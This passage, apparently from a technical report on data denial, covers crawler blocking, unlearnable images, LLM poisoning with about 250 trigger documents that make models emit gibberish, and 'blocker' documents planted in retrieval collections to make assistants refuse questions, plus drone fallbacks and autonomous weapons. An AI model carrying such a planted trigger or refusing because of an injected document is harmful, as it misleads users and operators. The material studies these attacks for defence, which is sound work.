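Refusals are spread unevenly, which makes the lost text harder to replace with similar pages from elsewhere. The effect resembles selective withholding, though nobody is coordinating it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

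Suppose a developer used to collect 1,000 reputable pages and 1,000 others, and now loses 60% of the reputable pages and 9% of the others. That leaves 400 and 910, so the reputable share falls from 50% to 31%. The developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining reputable page about 2.3 times. But if only the missing newspapers reported on a particular town council, weighting can't recover that reporting.

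The change in real training data looks smaller than this example suggests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl. Text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, and text from news outlets with a record of accurate reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They don't claim that blocking caused either change. Their discussion also mentions increases in partisan text of 43.5% and 54.6%, which don't appear in their results. Scores from a model that rates text for educational quality did not decline, and the share of FineWeb that passed the model's threshold rose slightly, but these scores don't measure whether particular facts are missing.

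*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) tested the effect of these restrictions directly by training models of 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) with and without the restricted pages. Excluding sites that had opted out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The likely reason is that few sources supply specialised text, just as only a few clients in federated learning can supply rare data. Developers should therefore measure coverage by subject rather than rely on the total amount of text.

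### Pictures with a false cue

An owner can also publish an image and still keep a model from learning from it. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding a faint pattern that reveals the image's label. Suppose every photograph of a dog carries one pattern and every photograph of a cat another. A model trained on them can sort the photographs by pattern without learning what a dog looks like. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which have no such pattern.

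The owner finds the patterns by solving

min<sub>θ</sub> min<sub>δ</sub> average of L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an image, y<sub>i</sub> its label, δ<sub>i</sub> the change to the image, f<sub>θ</sub> a model with settings θ, and L the model's error. Ordinary training adjusts only θ. The owner alternates between training the model for a few steps and adjusting the images to reduce its error, until the model gets nearly all of them right. Someone trying to fool a finished model would instead choose δ to increase the error. Because the altered images already produce such small errors, training on them does little to make a new model learn anything beyond the changes.

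Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10's small photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A standard network trained on the original images was about 95% accurate on new ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 20% when each training image had its own pattern of changes, and to about 16% when all images in a class shared one.

The method works far less well when only some of the images carry a pattern. In Huang's tests, a model trained on a mixture did about as well as one trained on the clean images alone. The altered images were therefore useless to the model, a clear case of denial, but it could still learn from the rest. A photographer who supplies one dog picture in a thousand can prevent the model from learning from hers, but it will still learn to recognise dogs from the others.

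### Countermeasures and hardened versions

Developers soon found ways to counter the cue. In adversarial training, the model learns from images with small changes chosen to mislead it, so it can't rely on a faint pattern. Other methods convert the images to greyscale, compress them, or clean them up with another model. Researchers on the owners' side responded with patterns designed to survive each of these treatments. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes patterns that withstand adversarial training, filtering or image restoration, and others aimed at models that have already learned from clean pictures.

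Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) describe GAA, one of the latest countermeasures, in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. They first train a model on the protected images until it depends on the false cue. A second program then searches up to 18 kinds of image change, such as shearing and blurring, for combinations that make this model fail. A combination that does so has probably destroyed the cue, so they apply it to the images when training the final model.

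They compared GAA with random combinations of the same changes and with UEraser, an older method that uses three hand-picked kinds of change. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on images with each kind of protection.

| Protection | GAA | Random changes | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Huang's method | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |
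| NTGA | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.1% | 70.8% | 89.7% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 80.0% | 77.3% | 88.4% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |

UEraser beat GAA on all six methods. GAA had learned its changes from images protected by Huang's method, and those changes worked poorly against some of the other methods. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search for changes on NTGA images, GAA's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 85.9%. Two of the results for targeted adversarial poisoning are identical to those for Huang's method, which may be a copying error.

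On this evidence the developer has the advantage. Every training image was protected, the best case for the owner, yet UEraser still recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the test covers only one dataset of small images, and none of the owners' protection methods in it was designed to resist UEraser or GAA. Dang and colleagues argue that hardening a pattern against GAA would be difficult, but they haven't tried it.

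Timing also favours the developer, because the owner has to choose a pattern before publishing the picture, while the developer can keep a copy and wait for a better countermeasure. Zhang and colleagues suggest judging protection by how much more effort it makes learning take. UEraser's success is less complete by that standard, since it lengthens training from 30 passes through the data to 200, according to Dang and colleagues.

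### Tools for artists

Glaze and Nightshade apply similar ideas to image generators. Glaze makes small changes to an artist's work so that a model trained on it learns a different style and imitates the artist badly. Nightshade makes a model associate a word with the wrong kind of picture, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. The Nightshade paper reports that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a widely used image generator's response to a single prompt.

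The two tools raise different ethical questions. Glaze mainly protects the work of the artist who uses it, whereas Nightshade can spoil results for anyone who asks the model for a picture of a dog, including people who may not know where its training data came from. Nightshade's defenders can reply that the only developers it harms are those who take pictures without permission, and that it gives them a reason to ask.

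Neither tool offers lasting protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2024) shows that simple steps, such as enlarging the image with standard software, seriously weaken Glaze and similar tools. The tools may still help against developers who take no such steps, but artists can't assume that nobody will ever be able to learn from a picture they publish.

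### A count of documents or a share of the data

Poisoning a language model may take only a few hundred documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each linking a trigger phrase to meaningless text. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt and normal text otherwise.

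The larger models also learned from more clean text, in proportion to their size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked on both. This is probably because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so the clean text has no examples that would train the model to respond to it differently.

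The effect of withholding data usually depends on the share removed. If a training set has 1,000 pages about heart surgery and an owner removes 500, half of the material is gone. If the developer collects 20 times as much text and finds 20,000 such pages, removing 500 takes away only 2.5%, and the owner would have to remove 10,000 to have the same effect. The exception, as with flight logs, is information found in only one or two places, such as a small language's only dictionary, which its publisher can withhold by removing one document.

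An engineer should therefore express the budget for inserted documents as a number and the budget for withheld documents as a share of the material on each subject. Collecting more clean data does not defend against insertions. A single author rarely controls a large share of the material on a subject, but a big publisher might, and so might a platform that changes a default for thousands of sites. Voting among separately trained models can protect a small classifier, but it is impractical here because withstanding 250 insertions would take at least 500 language models.

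Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get such documents past a developer's filters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. The study leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complicated behaviour.

### Stopping a system from answering

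Many language models also look up documents while answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds a few passages related to the question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. Site owners can withhold pages at this stage too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5% of the million most visited sites refused the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, fewer than the 10.6% that refused OpenAI's training crawler.

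An adversary can also stop a model from answering a question by adding a document to the collection it draws on. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this a blocker document. Suppose a delivery company's assistant answers drivers' questions from a shared collection of notes. Someone adds a note that the search program will match to a question about icy roads, worded so that the model declines to answer. The driver gets no help, although the correct safety advice is still in the collection and the search may have found it.

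One document was enough to stop the system from answering a chosen question. The attacker didn't need to know which language model or search method the system used, and the document didn't need to contain an explicit instruction to refuse. How often the attack worked varied with the model and the method used to produce the document. Existing safety scores for language models didn't capture this weakness. A refusal is hard to recognise as an attack, because refusing is often the right response when the sources are poor.

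They discuss several defences, each with a weakness:

- **Filtering out strange text** can catch documents that a computer search has assembled from unlikely strings of words. It is less use against a fluent note written by a person.
- **Rewording the question** before searching may stop the blocker from matching it, but a close paraphrase may still find the same document.
- **Retrieving more passages** gives the model more true material to work from. The attacker can respond by adding more blockers.

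*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) describes a system that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If the assistant retrieves ten passages and a blocker makes the model decline to answer from one, the other nine can still supply the advice about icy roads. This takes more computation and works badly when only one passage contains the answer or when the model has to combine facts from several. The delivery company should also limit who can add notes to the collection, since a blocker has no effect until someone adds it.

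## Detecting denial and choosing a fallback

Many defences start working only after the software detects that its data is missing or wrong. A drone can't switch from lidar to camera while it still treats the lidar data as reliable. According to a University of Edinburgh (2025) notice about a research project with the defence company Leonardo, experienced people are good at sensing when a system is going wrong, but the designers of an autonomous system have to build that ability into its algorithms.

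Several simple checks can do part of this job, and each one misses some kinds of denial.

| Check | What it notices | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals | A dead link or device | Someone who passes on the heartbeat and drops other messages |
| Sequence numbers | Gaps between the messages that arrive | A total cut, because no later message reveals the gap |
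| Expected rate | A fall in traffic that has no fixed schedule | Small losses, or deleted reports replaced with forgeries |
| Comparison with a prediction | Sudden jumps | A counterfeit that drifts slowly |
| Comparison between sensors | One sensor that disagrees with the others | An attack on something the sensors share |
| Comparison of gaps with an outside record | Losses related to content | Losses related to something nobody else recorded |

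### Noticing missing data

Suppose a drone's radio sends a heartbeat every second, and 5% of heartbeats go missing for ordinary reasons, independently of each other. An alarm set to go off after one miss would sound falsely about three times a minute. Three misses in a row happen by chance about once every 2.3 hours, and five in a row about once in 39 days, but waiting for five means a real outage goes undetected for five seconds. Ordinary losses tend to cluster, so the actual rate of false alarms would be higher.

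The heartbeat has to come from the part whose failure matters. When Erba's team suspended the inertial chip, a heartbeat from the flight computer alone would still have looked normal. Each heartbeat should include a fresh reading and a signature so that nobody can replay an old one.

Customers' delivery reports follow no timetable, so the operator can only compare the number received with the usual number. Suppose it normally receives 100 a day, give or take 10, and investigates any day with fewer than 70. If someone removes 20 reports a day, this check catches the loss on only about one day in eight. A weekly total makes the same loss much easier to detect, because the operator would expect 700 reports, give or take 26, and receive about 560. Longer windows reveal smaller losses but take longer to do so, and the operator first has to allow for weekends and holidays.

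### Noticing implausible data

A Kalman filter catches sudden jumps if it rejects measurements more than three standard deviations from its prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, this test also rejects 0.27% of good measurements. For a receiver that delivers ten fixes a second, that is one false rejection every 37 seconds on average, so a single rejection shouldn't trigger a drastic response.

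A counterfeiter can stay inside the limit by moving the false position slowly. Suppose a satellite fix typically differs from its prediction by 2 metres, so the software rejects any difference over 6. The counterfeiter starts from the drone's true position and shifts the false one sideways by half a metre a second. If the filter corrects 30% of the difference once a second, its estimate follows about 1.7 metres behind the false position, well within the limit. After a minute, the estimate is wrong by nearly 30 metres.

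Averaging the differences makes this harder for the counterfeiter, because ordinary errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. The average of 30 differences should typically be within about 0.4 metres of zero, so a steady 1.7 metres stands out. The counterfeiter could slow the drift to 0.1 metres a second, which averaging would probably not detect, but would then need five minutes to cause the same error. A camera fix every two minutes would reveal the counterfeit before the error grew much beyond 12 metres.

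Data can also be too steady. A working sensor's readings vary slightly, so an inertial chip that returns exactly the same value 20 times in a row has probably stopped measuring. A check for such repeats would catch the constant values in Erba's tests but not the random noise.

A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. With three, the software can use the two that agree, unless the same attack has affected both. For example, if a drone recalibrates its barometer from satellite altitude, the barometer and the satellite receiver might agree on a false height.

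### Noticing that losses depend on content

To check whether losses depend on content, the operator needs an outside record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flight logs are missing, and a weather service recorded strong wind during 100 of the flights. If the losses had nothing to do with wind, about five of the missing logs would come from windy flights. Finding 20 would be strong evidence of a link with wind, but not of an adversary, because gusts can also cause crashes that destroy logs.

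The operator can also send test records through the same channel. Suppose it sends 100 reports of successful deliveries and 100 of failed ones. If all the success reports arrive but only 70 of the failure reports do, something along the way is treating the two kinds differently. The test records have to look like ordinary reports, or an adversary will let them through and keep removing the real ones.

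### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one time window in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks while raising false alarms in 1% of clean windows. In 100,000 windows, it will catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 clean windows. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms will be real.

In general, if a share b of windows is under attack, the detector catches a share d of attacks and raises false alarms in a share f of clean windows, then

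share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

A detector that caught every attack would raise the figure only to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Adding a second, weaker check with independent errors, and requiring both checks to agree, would also raise it to about 50%. If the second check were as good as the first, the figure would be 91%. However, two checks on the same satellite receiver would both go off whenever the drone flew between tall buildings, so their errors wouldn't be independent.

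The figure also depends on where the drone is. Near a known jammer, where perhaps one window in ten is under attack, the original detector's alarms are right 92% of the time. The same alarm can therefore justify a stronger response near a front line than over a quiet suburb.

If 9% of alarms are real attacks, the operator pays for about 11 responses for every attack it detects. That comes to about €1.10 per detected attack if each response is to slow down, at €0.10 in lost time, and about €110 if each response is to abandon the delivery, at €10. The first response should therefore be cheap and easy to undo, such as slowing down, switching to a spare sensor or setting suspect records aside without deleting them.

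The choice of fallback also shouldn't depend on working out whether the cause is an attack or a fault. A drone that doesn't know its position needs the same immediate help whether the cause is a jammer or a broken aerial. Accusing a contributor or calling the police can wait for evidence. Sometimes there isn't time even for a cautious response. A drone can crash within seconds of losing its inertial data, so a spare inertial unit has to take over automatically.

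### Fallbacks in order of lost function

A fallback is the reduced behaviour a system switches to when its data is no longer good enough. The table lists the main fallbacks for the delivery drone, ordered from least to most function lost.

| Fallback | What the drone can still do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on predictions | Everything, with growing errors | A good estimate when the data stopped |
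| Slow down | Everything, but later | Spare battery charge |
| Rely on the remaining sensors | The flight, but perhaps not the landing | Sensors without the same weakness, and software trained to use them alone |
| Decline to decide | Fly, but not choose a landing spot | Somewhere safe to wait |
| Ask a person | Whatever that person approves | A working link and someone free to answer |
| Stop or return | Nothing useful | A safe place to land, or a way to find home |

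A drone may use several of these fallbacks together or skip some of them. The later ones can depend on the data that has just been lost. A drone without a satellite fix may be unable to find its way home, and one without a radio link can't receive help. If a jammer cuts both, the drone may have to land where it is, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover while its software looks for a clear spot. The operator should check which fallbacks remain for each row of its channel table and for likely combinations of rows.

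Declining to decide makes sense when waiting does little harm. If a wrong landing is 100 times as bad as a minute of hovering and waiting takes five minutes, the drone should wait whenever the chance of a wrong landing is above 5%, provided the delay is likely to bring better data. A credit model can likewise pass an incomplete application to a member of staff.

### When to switch

How long the drone can safely carry on depends on how fast its uncertainty grows, which the filter already calculates, and on the cost of an error. Let p(t) be the chance that the position error after t seconds is larger than the free space beside the drone. A simple rule is to begin the fallback as soon as

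p(t + T) × C ≥ F,

where T is the time the fallback takes, C the cost of a collision and F the cost of the fallback, including its own risks.

Suppose the drone is flying 10 metres from a building. Its position error is typically 1 metre at the start, and its speed error 0.2 metres a second. A collision would cost €5,000 and landing early costs €10, so the drone should land before the chance of collision exceeds 0.2%. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance reaches 0.2% after about 17 seconds. Landing takes five seconds, so the drone should begin after about 12.

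| Change to the example | When to begin landing |
|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds |
| A collision costs 1,000 times as much | 5 seconds |
| The speed error is twice as large | 3 seconds |

In this example, doubling the speed error shortens the wait more than treating a collision as 1,000 times worse, partly because large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Large errors are more common in practice, so the engineer should replace the curve with errors measured on test flights, and shouldn't rely on the rule when it depends on chances as small as one in 500,000.

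Slowing down can delay errors that grow with distance, such as those that build up when the drone measures its movement from successive camera images. It does little to limit inertial drift, which grows with time whether or not the drone moves.

The condition for returning to normal operation should be stricter than the one for leaving it. Otherwise the drone might switch back and forth every few seconds, and an adversary could choose when it switches. Ten seconds of consistent data from two independent sources would be a reasonable starting point for the return condition.

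### Fallbacks as targets

An adversary who can trigger a safe stop can use it to shut the system down. If every drone lands as soon as it loses its satellite fix, someone with a jammer can halt deliveries across a neighbourhood without damaging anything. Someone who knows where the drones land might also steal the parcels.

A drone is harder to stop if it can fly for longer without a position fix. At 15 metres a second, a drone that lands after two seconds without a fix will come down if the jammer covers 30 metres of its route. If it can fly for a minute on its camera and inertial unit, the jammer has to cover 900 metres. The operator can also choose landing sites that are hard to predict and require evidence from two channels before a disruptive fallback begins, although requiring two channels delays the response when only one has really failed.

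An adversary may also want to push the system onto a weaker channel. If jamming an encrypted radio makes a drone switch to an unencrypted one, the adversary can then send it false commands. The fallback channel therefore needs at least as much protection as the original.

An adversary can also target staff by repeatedly triggering false alarms, until they miss a real attack or someone switches the detector off. The operator should count how often each fallback occurs and where, because a cluster of fallbacks, such as 30 harmless landings in one street, may itself be the attack.

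### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

A power cut that disrupted Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how a fallback can fail when every vehicle needs it at once, although no adversary was involved. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

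Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead, according to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). During one outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

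Waymo's account doesn't say how many staff were answering, how long the cars waited or how many stopped, so the load on each person is unknown. But a queue can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next request will take 15 minutes to reach someone. Waiting cars make no new requests, which eventually limits the queue, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

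Some cars also blocked others. According to a post on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff might have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately, so more staff alone might not have solved the problem.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but Waymo hasn't published how often a human answer changed what a car did. That figure would help show how much safety the cars lose by asking less. Waymo will also have to protect the new outage data channel against loss and false reports.

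Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake would be a harder test than a power outage because it could also damage the phone network. The cars would then have to find a safe place to stop without human guidance.

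An operator can prepare by estimating how many requests would arrive if every vehicle in a district lost the same channel, and comparing that with the number its staff can answer. If the staff can't keep up, vehicles should start parking before the queue gets long, because a car parked at the kerb causes much less trouble than one waiting in a junction for an answer.

### Weapons that gain autonomy when jammed

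The fallbacks above reduce what a machine does, but some armed forces want weapons that respond to lost contact by finding and attacking targets on their own.

The military argument starts from the weakness of the radio link. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that most unmanned systems fall or drift off course when they lose their link. A jammer alone can defeat a drone that always turns back when jammed. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly important because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It adds that people don't continuously supervise many conventional weapons after launch either, so human judgment should come before a commander releases the weapon.

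It is unclear how far armies have got with autonomous drones. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet it describes Russia's V2U as fully autonomous and says Russia is already fielding such systems. In Ukraine, onboard guidance mostly completes an attack after a pilot has chosen the target, which is a much narrower task than carrying out a whole mission.

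Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. It considers human judgment essential for complying with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. More than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross support a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions.

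Losing the link makes these concerns more serious. A commander who approves an attack at ten o'clock can't call it off if a bus full of civilians arrives at five past. An enemy who jams the radio may also jam satellite positioning, so the weapon would take over the decision when it was least able to make it well. Jamming would also let the enemy choose when human control ended.

A US rule introduced in 2012 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) no longer contains this rule. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires weapons to work as expected against enemies who take countermeasures. A weapon that can't complete an attack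 within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from its operator.

Suppose a commander gives a weapon 20 minutes to find targets in a certain area, and the enemy jams its link after five. The directive doesn't explicitly require the weapon to stop when it loses the link, but the weapon would have to stop after 20 minutes because it couldn't reach an operator for permission to continue.

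Dropping the old rule may change less in practice than it seems to. The directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when jammed would therefore count as autonomous. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use, except for certain defensive and non-lethal systems. The 2012 policy also allowed autonomous weapons after senior review. But removing the rule gives reviewers more discretion, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

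The policy may change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by early September, and reviewed every year. No updated text appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by October 2027, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

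NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that new US targeting guidance foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. The guidance acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official said a person is always involved in critical decisions. But nobody can monitor a weapon through a jammed link, so such a system needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

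The 2012 rule is a sensible default for semi-autonomous weapons, because it lets a weapon finish an attack on a target someone has chosen but prevents jamming from widening the weapon's authority. A commander could add a time limit, so that approval expires a few minutes after the link fails. That would reduce the risk to civilians who arrive later without making every jammed weapon turn back. Even with a time limit, the rule wouldn't satisfy a commander who needs to attack targets that nobody has found before the link fails. For those targets, the military argument and the humanitarian objection still can't be reconciled.

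## Testing whether a system withstands data denial

An operator may have a good defence and a sensible fallback for every channel and still not know whether they work together. The drone might cope with losing either its satellite fix or its lidar, but crash if both fail during a descent. A test has to cut data off in the ways an adversary would and measure how the whole system behaves, including its detectors and fallbacks.

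### A test procedure

1. **Choose the channels.** Start with each row of the channel table, then add combinations. Pairs with a shared weak point come first, such as the satellite receiver and the radio link, because someone with a jammer may be able to cut both.
2. **Vary how much is lost.** Test the adversary's full budget, some smaller amounts and at least one larger amount, in case the budget is wrong.
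3. **Vary the pattern.** Remove the same total as scattered losses, as one long outage and by content, for example by blocking every wind reading above 8 metres a second.
4. **Vary the moment of onset.** Start the loss at take-off, in level flight, during a turn and in the last ten metres of a descent.
5. **Bring the data back.** Restore true data in some trials and slightly wrong data in others. A false position is most likely to get through just after a long outage.

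When a channel supplies training data, each trial involves retraining the system, and the denial starts at a point in the data stream, such as the week before the first snow.

The number of trials grows quickly. The drone's six flight channels can fail singly or in 15 pairs, which makes 21 cases. With four amounts, three patterns, four onsets and two kinds of return, there are 2,016 conditions. Running each one 300 times takes more than 600,000 simulated flights. If each takes a minute, 100 computers can finish in just over four days. The operator can then fly the worst conditions on the real drone, along with some ordinary ones, to check that its errors match the simulator's.

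The tester also has to reproduce the way a channel fails in practice. If a test script labels the lidar data as missing, the software never has to detect the loss. It is better to blind the lidar or replay output from a blinded one. Testers should do any real jamming in a shielded room, because jamming outdoors could affect passing aircraft and is illegal in most countries.

### What to record

| Measure | What to write down |
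|---|---|
| Performance against loss | The score at each amount of loss, separately for each group or condition the system serves |
| Time to failure | The shortest and average time from onset to failure, and how many runs didn't fail |
| Confidence | The system's stated confidence beside its actual accuracy |
| False fallbacks | How often the system falls back when nobody has interfered with its data |
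| Recovery time | The time from the return of data until errors and behaviour are back to normal |

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal an attack that degrades a whole model. But these measures can miss data withholding aimed at one group, so the tester needs a separate score for each group.

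An average time to failure can mislead because it leaves out any runs that didn't fail during the test. Suppose four of ten flights crash, after six seconds on average, and the other six are still flying when the test ends. "Four crashes in ten flights, the first after three seconds" is more useful than "an average of six seconds to failure" to an engineer who has to decide how quickly the fallback must begin.

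A model's confidence should fall when its accuracy does. Suppose a drone's landing model is right 95% of the time with all its sensors and 70% without lidar, and the drone lands only when the model is more than 90% confident. If the model's confidence typically drops to about 70% without lidar, the drone will skip most landings. If it stays at about 93%, the drone will make most of them, and about 30% of those will be mistakes.

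The same results should include false fallbacks. A drone that lands at the first odd reading would do well in every crash test but deliver few parcels. Vassilev's group recommends measuring a defence's effects on accuracy, robustness and other qualities together, because a design that improves one quality but worsens another isn't clearly better overall.

The tester should also interrupt the recovery. If the drone needs ten seconds of consistent data before it returns to normal, someone who jams it for two seconds in every eleven can keep it in its fallback indefinitely.

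### Why random tests overstate robustness

Many researchers test a system by deleting inputs at random. Suppose the drone completes 300 such trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>.

A drone that fails in 1% of trials or more would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

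The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the operator flies 300 times over the same street on one calm afternoon, the flights share most of their conditions and provide much less evidence than 300 flights on different routes and days.

The bound also applies only to conditions drawn the same way as the tests, and an adversary doesn't draw them at random. Suppose the drone can withstand 999 of 1,000 possible patterns of loss and always crashes under the other one. In 300 random trials, the tester has a 74% chance of never meeting that pattern. The drone's failure rate under random loss is only 0.1%, well within the bound, but an adversary who finds the fatal pattern can use it every time.

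Real systems have far more than 1,000 possible patterns of missing data. There are about 17 trillion ways to lose ten measurements out of 100, and the losses are consecutive in only 91 of them. A tester who picks one at random has about one chance in 190 billion of testing one of those 91, although a single unbroken outage is the easiest pattern for a jammer to produce.

Security researchers have often made this mistake with altered inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and failed against better ones. In one study, attacks designed for particular defences defeated 13 of them. In another, researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Those attacks changed data instead of withholding it, but in either case a tester who never tries to beat a defence will overrate it.

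### Searching for the worst pattern

In an adaptive test, an opponent with knowledge of the defence chooses which data to remove. The opponent is usually a program, and the tester limits it to a budget from the channel table, such as ten seconds without satellite positioning in a two-minute flight.

If the opponent can only start and stop an outage on whole seconds, a single ten-second outage has 111 possible starting times, and the tester can try them all. Two five-second outages can be arranged in 6,216 ways, which is still manageable in a simulator. Five two-second outages can be arranged in about 153 million ways, so the tester needs a search.

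A simple search starts with the worst pattern found so far, moves one outage by a second, and keeps the change if it does more harm. It then tries another change, such as moving the outage to a different channel. The program should score each flight by how close the drone came to an obstacle. If it recorded only whether the drone crashed, nearly all patterns would score the same, and the scores wouldn't show which changes brought the drone closer to crashing. The search can also get stuck on a pattern that no small change makes more harmful, so the tester should run it from many starting points.

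A learned opponent can react during the flight. The tester trains it by trial and error, rewarding it for damage and penalizing it for each second of blocking. Crude opponents are also worth running because they sometimes beat a learned one, as periodic blocking did in the outage-timing study. Real adversaries often prefer crude methods too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 that attackers had made to evade the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images, without elaborate calculation.

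The opponent should know the drone's full design, because an adversary may be able to buy one and take it apart. The tester should run the search twice, once letting the opponent see everything during the flight and once letting it see only what the channel table allows. If the drone fails only the first test, its safety depends on keeping the extra information from the adversary.

The opponent must also be allowed to attack several channels at once. Extra types of sensor don't automatically make a model more robust, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences designed for attacks on one type of data are unlikely to withstand simultaneous attacks on several.

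When the search finds a failure, the engineers fix it and the tester starts a new search, because the fix may have created a weakness elsewhere. If the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, since the program chose its trials instead of drawing them at random. The tester can report only how extensive the search was. The tester can judge the search by switching off a defence and checking whether the program finds the resulting weakness. If it doesn't, its failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that there are none.

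### What a formal certificate adds

A search can miss the worst pattern of missing data, whereas a formal certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular result. For example, Model B, the landing model described earlier, still detects its obstacle without the three largest of its four inputs, so it must also detect it under the other 13 ways of deleting one to three inputs. Deep Partition Aggregation gives a similar guarantee for deleted training records.

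Proofs are harder for neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues write that formal verification takes a lot of computing, copes poorly with large networks and supports only some mathematical operations. Another method, randomised smoothing, finds the model's most likely prediction when random noise is added to the input, and usually certifies only some predictions. Both methods mainly protect against small changes to an input, so their guarantees don't normally cover a lidar that goes blank. With three sensors, the engineer can instead run the model on all seven combinations of working sensors for each recorded scene. This shows how the model handles missing sensors in those scenes, though it may behave differently in new ones.

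Every certificate also depends on assumptions that the proof doesn't test.

| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The adversary can't exceed the budget | Ask someone with the adversary's access to try to delete or block more |
| The software follows the mathematics | Delete some records, retrain, and check that no more votes change than the proof allows |
| The certified answer is correct | Measure accuracy on complete data |
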